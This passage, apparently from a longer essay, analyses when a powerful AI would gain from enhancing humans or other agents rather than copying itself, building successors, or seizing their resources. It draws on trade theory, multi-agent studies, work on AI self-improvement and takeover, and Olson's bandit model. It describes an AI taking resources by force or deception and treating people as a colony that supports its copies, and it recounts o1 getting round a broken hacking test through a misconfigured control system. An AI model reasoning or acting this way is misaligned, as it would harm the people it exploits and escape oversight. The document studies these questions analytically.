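### When a partner's progress removes the gain

It matters whether A enhances B at making parts or at making designs. In the table, A and B trade at half a design per part as long as B will accept that rate.

| B's output in an hour | Lowest price B would accept for a part | A's gain per hour from trade |
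|---|---|---|
| 1 design or 5 parts | 0.2 designs | 2.5 designs |
| 1 design or 10 parts | 0.1 designs | 5 designs |
| 5 designs or 5 parts | 1 design | None |

When B can make 10 parts, A buys them all for 5 designs instead of giving up 10 designs to make them. This assumes A can use all 10. If it needs only 5, its gain stays at 2.5 designs unless the price falls. If A uses all 10, joint output rises by 5 parts, which are worth 5 designs to A. A gets half of that, so D is 5 and A's share s is 0.5.

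When B can make 5 designs, it gives up one design for every part, just as A does. B won't accept less than one design for a part, and A won't give more, so trade stops. A goes back to making 5 designs and 5 parts, and B makes 5 designs for itself. Together they have 10 designs and 5 parts, the same as before the enhancement. D is zero, and A has used its own resources to move 2.5 designs an hour from itself to B. This happens even though B hasn't cheated or threatened anyone and is still only half as fast as A at both jobs.

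Economists know this effect from international trade. In a 2004 article, Paul Samuelson showed that a poor country's progress in making what a rich country exports can eliminate the rich country's gains from trade. In *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000), Ralph Gomory and William Baumol argued that a rich country benefits while a very poor partner develops, but that beyond a certain point the partner's further progress harms the rich country. In the example, A can lose only its gains from trade, because it can always go back to supplying itself.

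If B keeps improving as a designer, the gain from trade returns. Suppose B can make 20 designs or 5 parts. It gives up 4 designs for every part, so A now has the comparative advantage in parts. If they trade 2 designs for each part, A can make 10 parts, trade 5 of them, and end up with 10 designs and 5 parts, which is more than it had at the start. The damage was greatest when both agents gave up the same number of designs for each part, much as teaching did most harm on the ring when it turned one agent into a copy of the other. But B is now twice as good at designing as its teacher, and A relies on it for all its designs.

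An enhancer that cares only about its gains from trade should therefore make the recipient better at producing what it already sells. The recipient may prefer a skill that makes it less dependent on the enhancer. B can get 5 designs an hour by learning to make 10 parts an hour and trading them to A, or by learning to make the 5 designs itself, in which case it doesn't need A as a customer.

### Why people don't trade with ants

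People who doubt that an advanced AI would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that they misunderstand why. Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue into small cracks, chasing other insects off crops, looking for smoke inside walls, or leaving the house before someone kills them. People can kill ants and take their dirt and crumbs, but they can't get much of this work by force.

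Grace roughly estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean a floor. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she guesses that $5 would be enough to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip an animal carcass. If they take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), they move about 70 grams a day, which she thinks is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The colony could clean that floor for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour. Crumbs scattered over a floor may be harder to collect than meat from a carcass. But if the job would take a person an hour, the ants would still be cheaper at several times that price.

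According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate what they want done or that they would pay for it. Besides language, ants may lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and stable identity to keep a promise made five minutes earlier.

Grace's diagnosis suggests that the most valuable enhancement would be the ability to understand instructions, though she doesn't discuss enhancing ants. Suppose a recipient could do work worth 100 a day, but the enhancer can use only 5 percent of it because it can't explain what it wants for the rest. Doubling the recipient's skill would add 5 a day, while enabling it to understand instructions for half of the work would add 45. In the cafeteria, ants that could follow instructions would save about $11,000 a year by replacing an hour of human cleaning with $5 worth of sugar, but making them stronger or faster without that ability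 would save nothing.

An enhancer might overcome the obstacle by learning to communicate in the recipient's own way, without making the recipient any more capable. Grace thinks an AI could probably work out how to talk to ants better than people can. The incentive to enhance is strongest where the obstacle is the recipient's own poor memory or understanding.

Grace thinks the analogy with ants is misleading in two directions. AI systems can communicate with people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply, and she thinks useful trade needs only a few shared concepts. But ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people do. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. Communication would be the most valuable ability to give an ant, but people already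 have it, so an AI's case for enhancing them would have to rest on the other abilities it would give them.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can use teams of language models to measure the value of dividing work when communication is possible but uses resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each team about the same total computing budget as a single agent.

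They organised the teams in four ways. In independent teams, members worked separately and a final step joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the members debated. Hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the change for the best and worst forms of team.

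| Task | Single agent | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all tasks and forms of organisation, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues explain the differences by how easily the work splits up. In financial analysis, one agent can study the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In crafting, each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team needlessly assigned the recipe to one member and the inventory to another, then spent much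 of its budget on messages.

They also report that additional agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This would weaken a very capable agent's reason to enhance others, since it should be above that level on most tasks. But the threshold is only a rough guide. Single agents solved 62.9 percent of the office tasks, and decentralised teams still did better. On the administration tasks, single agents were well below 45 percent, but centralised teams did much worse. The effect also loses statistical significance when the researchers allow for similarities among results from the same set of tasks.

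Teams needed more turns of reasoning to coordinate. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each member too little capacity to reason well. Even so, one of the weaker models they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best in a team of seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams developing applications used the fewest tokens (pieces of text) per agent when they had about eight agents. This measures resource use rather than success, but both results fit Becker and Murphy's view that the best team size depends on the work.

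*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes adding agents to a system from giving agents new capabilities. An enhancer can do either, and should compare what the next unit of resources would achieve in each case. In the trials by Kim and colleagues, more capable models did better under every form of organisation, while larger teams helped only on some tasks. This favours improving an existing partner over adding another of the same kind, unless improvement takes far more resources.

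Some of the trials mixed strong and weak models, which is closer to an enhancer's situation. In centralised teams doing web research, strong workers with a weak coordinator outperformed weak workers with a strong coordinator, whichever company's models they used. So an agent that directs weaker ones may gain a good deal by making them more capable, but it might gain more by replacing them with stronger ones. In a preliminary comparison, centralised teams of mixed ability scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger member. All these results come from one kind of task and from models as their makers released them, the strongest dating from 2025, with no training to help the weaker models work better with the stronger ones.

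### Understanding everyone can be a burden

Although communication is valuable, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, found that it often isn't best for every member of a team to understand every other. They call agents specialists if they can interpret the actions of few other agents and generalists if they can interpret many, regardless of their skill at a task.

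Their agents are simple search programs, not language models. Each team adjusts 32 variables, divided equally among its members, to get the highest score it can on one of 30 mathematical tasks. An agent changes only its own variables and considers only the agents it understands. The researchers ran about 1.7 million trials, varying the team size, the network of who understood whom, and how far an agent could search in one step.

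When agents could search 10 percent of a variable's range in either direction, teams of eight in which nobody understood anyone else averaged 0.956 out of 1, while teams in which everyone understood everyone averaged 0.896. When agents could search only 0.1 percent, teams with complete understanding did better, averaging 0.674 compared with 0.628 for teams with none. At 1 percent, teams with no understanding scored higher but took longer.

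Meluso and colleagues suggest that agents taking very small steps need information about others to know which direction to go. For agents that search widely, though, each colleague they take into account adds combinations that the same computing budget must cover. Even with very small steps, some networks with only half of the possible links scored 99.7 percent as high as the complete network.

The value of broad understanding also depended on the task. It helped a great deal when agents had to synchronise their decisions, but teams that had to balance competing objectives did better with a few mediators connecting members who otherwise understood little of one another.

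These results don't undermine the case for teaching an ant to follow instructions, because even the isolated agents in the simulation know what kind of result they are trying to achieve, and an ant sweeping a cafeteria would not. But once a recipient knows what the enhancer wants, giving it a fuller understanding of everyone else's work may waste resources. All the members of a team in the simulation had the same search ability, so the results don't show how this changes when one agent is far more capable than the others.

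### Will AI systems really specialise?

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might advance from roughly the ability of one person to outperforming large organisations of human experts. One route they describe is specialisation. Agents that divide the work use fewer resources, the savings allow the group to grow, and a larger group can support narrower specialists, who save still more. They think this process did much to make human societies more capable. For example, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the scientific books of his time.

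But they are unsure whether AI will follow the same path. They write that specialisation in current AI teams is often superficial because the members are general models with different instructions. Many of the efficiency gains come from working in parallel, and an enhancer could get those by running more copies of itself.

Deeper specialisation might make other minds more valuable, but Genewein and colleagues also describe a way to achieve that specialisation without them. Developers could train one instance of an AI on many lifetimes' worth of simulated experience and then copy it as often as needed. An existing mind would be worth enhancing instead only if it offered something this training couldn't easily supply, such as knowledge that comes only from slow experience in the physical world.

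The AI researcher Beren Millidge took a more optimistic view of variety in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that seems to offer few distinct niches, he said, yet no single best plankton has replaced all the others. He gave several reasons. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns, and energy used for one ability isn't available for another. Each species also creates opportunities for others simply by existing. And when one species becomes very common, others do well by specialising in countering it, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

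The point about energy is close to the reasoning behind comparative advantage. Even an agent that could learn to do everything would have to choose what to do with its next hour, and that leaves work for others. Frequency-dependent selection gives less reason to enhance them. If the enhancer is the dominant agent, others gain by countering it, and making them more capable could help them do so. Plankton also don't need help from their competitors to occupy a niche. Millidge's argument gives a reason to expect that a powerful agent will have different minds to trade with, but whether it should put resources into improving them is a separate question.

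Millidge expects AI to remove much of what now keeps large organisations from growing. To expand his empire, a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. In Becker and Murphy's terms, λ would fall, and in the earlier example halving λ raised the best team size from 25 to 100. Millidge thinks the result could be enormous minds made of extremely specialised parts, much as an animal is made of cells. A liver cell can be so specialised because the rest of the body does everything else, but it isn't the body's trading partner in any ordinary sense. One commenter on the talk doubted that competition in such a world would favour even friendship or play, partly because an AI that obtains more chips can use them to run more copies of itself.

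## Copying itself, building a new agent or taking the resources instead

A highly capable agent that would profit from enhancing another mind may still decline if an alternative would bring a higher net return. The agent could run another copy of itself, improve itself, build a new agent for the job, or take the other mind's resources.

| Use of resources | Main cost | Return | What can go wrong |
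|---|---|---|---|
| Run a copy | Computing time | More of the work the agent already does | The copy has the same blind spots and may compete with the original |
| Improve itself | Research, training or new hardware | Better performance at everything it does | Its goals may change along with its abilities |
| Build a specialist | Design and training, then computing time | Great skill at one kind of task | The specialist may learn goals its builder never intended |
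| Take the recipient's resources | Force or deception, and the end of trade | Land, energy and equipment | The recipient may resist, and its own contribution disappears |
| Enhance the recipient | Teaching, tools or treatment | A share of the recipient's extra output | The recipient may leave or become a rival |

### What a copy costs

Starting a copy costs almost nothing. An online exchange, *The economic costs of running a single John von Neumann*, puts the price of sending the file at a few cents. The copy then needs computing power for as long as it works, and time to learn anything the original didn't know. A copy of the mathematician von Neumann, for example, would have to learn SQL, a database language created after his death. *AGIs as collectives* adds that copies doing research could share their discoveries, which makes running many of them more attractive.

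Unlike a copy or a new agent, a person already has a brain that uses no computing power, so the enhancer needs to teach them only once and the benefit can last for years.

How much the enhancer gives up by teaching depends on what else it could do with its time. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything, as long as computing power stays scarce. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The human should still see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine.

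Smith writes about AI that people own, but an AI deciding for itself would face the same choice. An hour it spends teaching the doctor also costs it $2,000 worth of engineering. Suppose the lesson makes each appointment worth $250 instead of $200. If the AI keeps the whole increase, the lesson pays for itself after 40 appointments. If it keeps a fifth, that takes 200 appointments. So scarce computing power gives an AI more reason to hire people, but also makes them more expensive to teach.

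The technology writer Steve Newman (2024), in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that Smith's reasoning leaves out too much. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than doing it. The available jobs may change faster than people can retrain. And an AI may work better as well as faster, which matters when the job uses something valuable. A commenter replied that AIs would be too expensive to use because they would be busy with more important projects. That answers the point about speed but doesn't account for wasted materials. If a person spoils 30 percent of the $1,000 of materials a job uses, the loss is $300. An AI whose time costs $200 would then be cheaper even if the person worked for free.

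Two of Newman's objections can be reasons to enhance, since a person who spoils too much material or needs long explanations might become worth employing after some training. Another, rapid change, is a reason not to, since the new skill might lose its value before the enhancer has recovered the resources spent on training.

### Copies that want the same thing

An enhancer also has to share the gains with an independent partner and make sure the partner keeps its agreement. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that copies with shared goals would avoid most of these problems. Employees have interests of their own, so companies have to monitor them and lose opportunities when people hide information from one another. These coordination costs limit how large companies can grow, and a company staffed by AIs loyal to a single person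 could grow much larger. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

Suppose that a copy and an enhanced partner would each produce 100 units. The partner keeps 50 and the enhancer uses 10 to check the partner's work, which leaves the enhancer with 40. With a copy, the enhancer gets all 100, minus what it uses to run the copy. The partner is therefore the better choice only if running the copy uses more than 60 units, before counting what the enhancer used to train the partner.

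In an earlier post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai suggests that AIs with different goals could also cooperate easily by merging into a single agent with a combined utility function. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would need laws to keep peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect people. Dai answers that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. If he is right, an enhancer would also have a reason to prefer recipients it can merge with, which would favour other AIs over humans and animals.

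But shared goals remove only the problems that come from conflicting interests. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested shared an assigned task and still needed far more turns of reasoning than single agents. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Dai's argument is strongest for work that is easy to divide but that people would otherwise quarrel over or hide things from one another about. It is weakest when the task is to find an answer that the original agent keeps missing.

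### Whether an agent can control what it creates

A copy may not share the original AI's goal if that goal is about what the AI itself does. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) imagines an AI that wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself. Its copy wants to maximise the amount that the copy bends, so the two compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common because developers usually reward an AI only for what it does itself.

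An AI that trains a more capable successor or retrains itself also risks goal misgeneralization, in which the AI being trained learns to value something that merely accompanied the reward. Salib describes an AI that received rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

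An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal for its own sake. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. The first AI couldn't copy its own goal into the successor either, because current methods leave such goals scattered across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

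Faster hardware would be a safer upgrade, since it requires no new training. But to get it, the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Salib adds that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities.

Salib concludes that an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a more capable system with its own goals. If it solves alignment before it recognises the danger, it will improve itself without waiting. Salib thinks it more likely that an AI will recognise the danger first, then learn how to improve itself, and solve alignment last. It would then hold off on improving itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would pause at around human-level ability "if AIs have their way". That is a big assumption, because developers can improve an AI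 without its consent.

The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already made a related argument with a formal model. He begins with what economists call a jungle economy, in which anyone can take everything that a weaker agent owns. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and f(s) describes how much those of strength s own. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with no strength and pays c(y) to reach strength y. It chooses y to maximise what it can take, less what it pays:

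∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose people own 100 units of resources in total, spread evenly over all levels of strength. If reaching strength y uses c(y) = 40y² units, each increase in strength brings in more than it uses, so the AI goes all the way to y = 1, takes 100, uses 40 and keeps 60. If c(y) = 80y², it stops at y = 0.625, having taken 62.5 and used 31.25.

Gans then changes one assumption. The AI can no longer gain strength directly and has to switch on another AI that specialises in gaining it. It will lose everything to that specialist if three conditions hold:

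- The two AIs want different things.
- The specialist wants more resources than the original AI and everyone no stronger than it hold between them.
- The specialist becomes stronger than the original AI.

A paperclip AI that foresees this leaves the specialist switched off, for the same reason that people might hesitate to switch on the paperclip AI. Gans gives a short version of the argument in VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* and concludes that the greater danger is a person who succeeds in building an AI with the goal of acquiring power.

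The result depends almost entirely on the new assumption, because an AI that could strengthen itself directly would still take everything in the first example. Salib considers both this assumption and Gans's assumption that the AI cannot solve alignment debatable, and he designed his own argument to avoid relying on them.

Neither author discusses enhancing an existing mind, and their arguments only partly apply to it. Gans's third condition fails as long as the recipient stays weaker than the enhancer, but his model leaves out coalitions, and several weaker recipients might combine against the enhancer. His first condition is more likely to hold for an existing mind than for a new one, because an existing mind already has its own goals, while the builder of a new agent has at least tried to choose its goals.

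Suppose a new, stronger agent has a 10 percent chance of opposing its creator and would win half the time if it did. The risk to the creator is then 5 percent. An existing mind that is still much weaker than its enhancer after enhancement might have a 60 percent chance of opposing the enhancer on something important but only a 2 percent chance of winning, a risk of 1.2 percent. If the enhancer raised it to equal strength, so that it would win half the time, the risk would be 30 percent. On these numbers, modest enhancement is safer than building a successor, but raising an existing mind to equal strength is much more dangerous than either.

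The strength of Salib's argument also depends on the kind of enhancement. Teaching a person mathematics will probably leave most of their goals unchanged, and the enhancer can judge the person by years of past behavior. Giving an artificial recipient more training could change its goals, just as training a successor could, so Salib's argument applies almost fully to that kind of enhancement.

If Salib and Gans are right, some alternatives to enhancing other minds become less attractive, and A may fall. An agent that distrusts successors and won't retrain itself has fewer ways to become more productive. It could still buy faster hardware, take resources from others or, if its goals don't refer to itself, run copies of itself.

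### What the recipient's resources are worth

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the most explicit model of when an agent will take resources. In each period, the agent divides its resources among the regions of its world. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and each action may use up resources or produce new ones.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions that yields more resources than it uses, as building solar panels can. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan includes getting resources from that region. Caring a little about the region doesn't necessarily protect it. If the extra resources would raise the agent's utility elsewhere from 100 to 112, and events in the region could change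 its utility by at most 5, the agent would still act there.

The theorem doesn't specify how the agent gets the resources. It could use force, trade, or enhance another mind if doing so returned more resources than it used. The agent chooses whatever gives the best result overall. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore predict that agents will trade only while trade yields more than force, and think this is likely to protect people only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

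They illustrate the result with a world made of strings of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to get one unit of energy, which ruins the digit permanently, or spend one unit to flip a digit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If its own region is 0000 and a region it doesn't care about is 1011, it burns all four digits of the second region and uses the energy to turn its own into 1111.

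In this example, no one can make a region more productive. A digit yields one unit of energy and then nothing, so cultivating a neighbour could never be better than burning it. The example shows what happens to a fixed stock of fuel, whereas enhancement is meant to increase what a mind will produce in the future.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits of their model. Its agent finds the best possible plan, which no real agent can do, and stands outside the world it acts on. The model can include other agents only if the main agent has some way to predict how they will respond. The model therefore describes what a very powerful maximiser would do if it could work out how, but doesn't establish when a real system would start to do it.

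### Horses and $77 of sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that superintelligent machines wouldn't leave Earth alone just because the solar system has so much energy. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so a machine collecting all the Sun's energy could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can easily afford it.

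People also can't count on earning the sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from it and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could earn the sunlight only by using it to make something the machine values more than whatever it could make with the same sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could do that.

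He accepts that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but says the usual arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Likewise, Europeans who wanted Native American land would not necessarily have gained more by leaving people on it and trading with them.

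The theory of comparative advantage also assumes that each party owns its labour and resources and can refuse a bad offer. A ruler who controlled two countries would still want each to specialise in what it did relatively well, but nothing in the theory would require the ruler to share the gain with the workers. The theory can explain how free parties benefit from trade, but it gives a stronger party no reason to leave a weaker one free.

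Simple algebra shows how hard it is for enhancement to change this result. Suppose the recipient uses E units of energy and produces u from each unit, and the enhancer keeps a share s of that output. The enhancer could produce v from each unit if it took the energy, but taking it would cost F. Leaving the energy with the recipient is better for the enhancer if

suE > vE − F

If the enhancer loses nothing by taking the energy and would keep only half of the recipient's output, enhancement yields more for it only when the recipient produces more than twice as much from each unit of energy as the enhancer would. Few enhancements could make a mind that started far behind that productive.

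The amount the enhancer loses by taking the energy, F, makes a large difference. Let E = 100, v = 1, s = 0.5 and F = 60. Taking the energy now yields 40. A recipient with u = 0.4 gives the enhancer 20, so the enhancer takes the energy. If enhancement raises u to 1, the recipient gives the enhancer 50, so enhancing the recipient is better than taking the energy as long as enhancement uses up less than 10.

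Smith recognises that computing power limits only AI, while people and AI both need energy, and that the owners of AI might drive energy prices so high that people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this. When he republished his essay in 2026, he described it as an argument for some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. Newman replies that relying on such a limit replaces an economic argument with a political one. In the algebra, laws that an enhancer has to obey raise F, but they would do little to restrain an agent that no government could control.

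Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the agent always wanting more energy. As evidence, he cites a hacking test of o1, a language model from OpenAI. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, started a new version of the program, and had it print the secret text o1 was meant to find. Yudkowsky adds that companies will keep replacing easygoing AIs with ones that pursue hard problems more persistently. But o1 was persistent at a task people had given it, which is weaker evidence that a machine would want all the available energy for itself.

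Even a machine that wanted all the resources might keep people. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. Earth receives roughly 20 megawatts of sunlight per person, so a machine could take nearly all of it and still leave enough to support the population. A person would then need to be worth only those 100 watts plus whatever it takes to turn energy into food. That condition is far easier to meet, but people who met it might keep very little of what they now own.

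### Whether the weaker partner still contributes

Experiments on people working with AI provide some evidence about what a weaker mind adds. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of them was better alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

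The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination tended to outperform both. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When the AI did better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, and did relatively better on creative work.

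The average is a limited guide for an enhancer because the person made the final decision in most of these experiments. In the hotel case, this meant the worse judge could overrule the better one. An enhancer would normally keep the final decision and could ignore advice it had reason to distrust. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they had the AI's help at the time, so this doesn't show that they learned anything they could use without it.

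*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. For more than 2,000 written medical cases, the researchers used a fixed rule to combine lists of possible diagnoses from doctors and five language models, without any discussion. Groups that included both doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, partly because doctors often had the right answer when the models missed it. The contrast with the hotel reviews suggests that whether the weaker partner helps can depend on how the group combines its answers. However, the models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the study does not measure how much doctors would add to the best models of 2026.

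A weaker partner can also contribute by doing a different part of the job. According to an article on Econlib, an economics website, algorithms have surpassed radiologists at reading chest X-rays, even for uncommon diseases. The radiologist still talks to the patient, coordinates with other doctors, and judges whether an abnormality requires treatment. An enhancer would gain more from improving the radiologist's judgement than from training them further in reading images. This advantage would last only while the AI could not do the rest of the job at lower cost.

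### When an existing mind beats a copy

The enhancer has to compare the recipient with the *next* copy of itself, which may be worth much less than the first. In the example of the doctor, an hour of the AI's time was worth $2,000 in engineering. Suppose the AI already runs so many copies that another one could find only $300 of work an hour. An hour of teaching then costs $300. If the AI still keeps $10 of the increase in the value of each appointment, it recovers the cost after 30 appointments instead of 200.

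Smith expects the opposite, that growing wealth will keep raising the value of AI's time. Even then, teaching could remain worthwhile if the value of the doctor's work rose just as quickly. The enhancer's incentive depends on how much the recipient's improvement is worth compared with the same hours of a copy's time.

Another copy of the agent is likely to be least useful when the existing copies have all failed to solve the remaining problems. A different mind then has an advantage, provided that the agent can recognise a correct answer. A different mind may also have something that more computing power can't quickly replace, such as years of experience in one place or the trust of people who won't deal with a machine. Enhancement has to strengthen the recipient's advantage rather than turn the recipient into a slower copy of the agent.

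The enhancer must also gain more from enhancing the recipient than it would from taking and using the recipient's resources. A person who lives on a small amount of energy is more likely to meet this condition than one who owns a large area of land. Laws and the recipient's ability to resist also help, because they make taking the resources less worthwhile.

The benefit of enhancing someone has to arrive before the enhancer finds an easier way to get it. Suppose a person needs five years to learn a skill and then uses it for twenty. If the enhancer will be able to train a specialist for the same work six years from now, it can count on only one year of benefit from the person. A week-long lesson that makes someone useful the next day could still be worthwhile.

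## Investing in others whose output one shares

Even when enhancing a recipient is the best use of an enhancer's resources, the amount it invests depends on how much of the extra output it can keep. Economists worked out much of the theory by studying bandits, kings and employers.

### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and defeated a large band led by a man called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asks why anyone would prefer a thief who stays and keeps taking from them to one who robs them and leaves.

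A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since another bandit will take it. People who expect to lose whatever they make soon stop making much, and then there is little to steal. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can instead take a regular share of what people produce. People then have a reason to produce more, and over time he collects more than he could by plundering. He also has a reason to prevent murder, since it leaves him fewer people to tax, and to pay for public goods whenever they increase his receipts by more than they cost.

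Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest. If a ruler receives a third of any increase in national income, he will spend on public goods until the last unit of spending raises income by three units. Olson therefore dislikes the metaphor of the predatory state. He thinks a settled ruler is less like a wolf than a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But the rancher also wants as much as he can get from the herd, and Olson expects the ruler to raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his receipts.

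A ruler has an interest in investing in subjects only if they produce a surplus. According to Olson, hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile.

The ruler's stake in his subjects' output also has to last. A ruler who expects to lose power soon gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it will yield in the time he has left. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in taxes, a ruler who expects to last five years will take it, and one who expects to last twenty will leave it alone (ignoring interest). This is why Olson thinks subjects could be sincere when they said "long live the king".

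*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) formalized the idea, and *Failures in Governance* (McGuire, 2001) restated and extended the model. Potential output Y(G) depends on G, the spending on public goods such as contract enforcement and protection against theft. Taxes discourage production, so at a tax rate of t people produce only a fraction r(t) of the potential. The ruler receives t × r(t) × Y(G) and pays for G. He sets the tax rate that maximizes t × r(t), then spends on public goods until the last unit of spending brings in exactly one unit of tax.

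In the example below, r(t) = 1 − t and Y(G) = 20√G.

| Who decides | Tax rate | Spending on public goods | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler who lives only on taxes | 50% | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| A ruling group that earns a quarter of all market income | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| The whole society, acting together | 25% | 14.1 | 56.3 |

The ruling group taxes less than the lone ruler because it loses market income of its own when taxes discourage production. McGuire shows that a group with a large enough stake, which in this example is a third of market income, will take nothing beyond what it earns and will make the same choices as the whole society would. An enhancer that uses its recipients' discoveries in its own work has a similar additional stake, so it has reason to invest more than its formal share of their output would justify.

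McGuire also considers a government that serves one population and rules another as an internal colony. It taxes the colony as heavily as a dictator would and invests there only until the last unit spent returns one unit in tax. It taxes its own people less and uses the colony's surplus to help pay for their public goods. An AI that cared about its own copies and treated people as a source of income could behave the same way. It would have some reason to make people more productive, but mostly so they could support the copies.

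### How much an enhancer should invest

A simpler version of the model gives a rule for enhancement. Let h be the resources an enhancer puts into a recipient, Y(h) the recipient's output, and t the share of that output the enhancer keeps. This is the share that the account at the start called s. Assume for now that it is fixed and doesn't affect how hard the recipient works. The enhancer's net return is

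tY(h) − h

One more unit of investment raises output by Y′(h), and the enhancer receives tY′(h) of the increase. If each additional unit adds less than the one before, the enhancer should invest until

tY′(h) = 1

The joint gain, Y(h) − h, is highest where Y′(h) = 1. An enhancer that keeps only part of the output stops investing before that point, because it pays the full cost of each additional unit but receives only part of the benefit.

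If Y(h) = 20√h, then Y′(h) = 10/√h, and the rule gives h = 100t².

| Enhancer's share t | Investment h | Output Y | Joint gain | Enhancer's net return | Recipient's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 60 | 51 | 9 | 42 |

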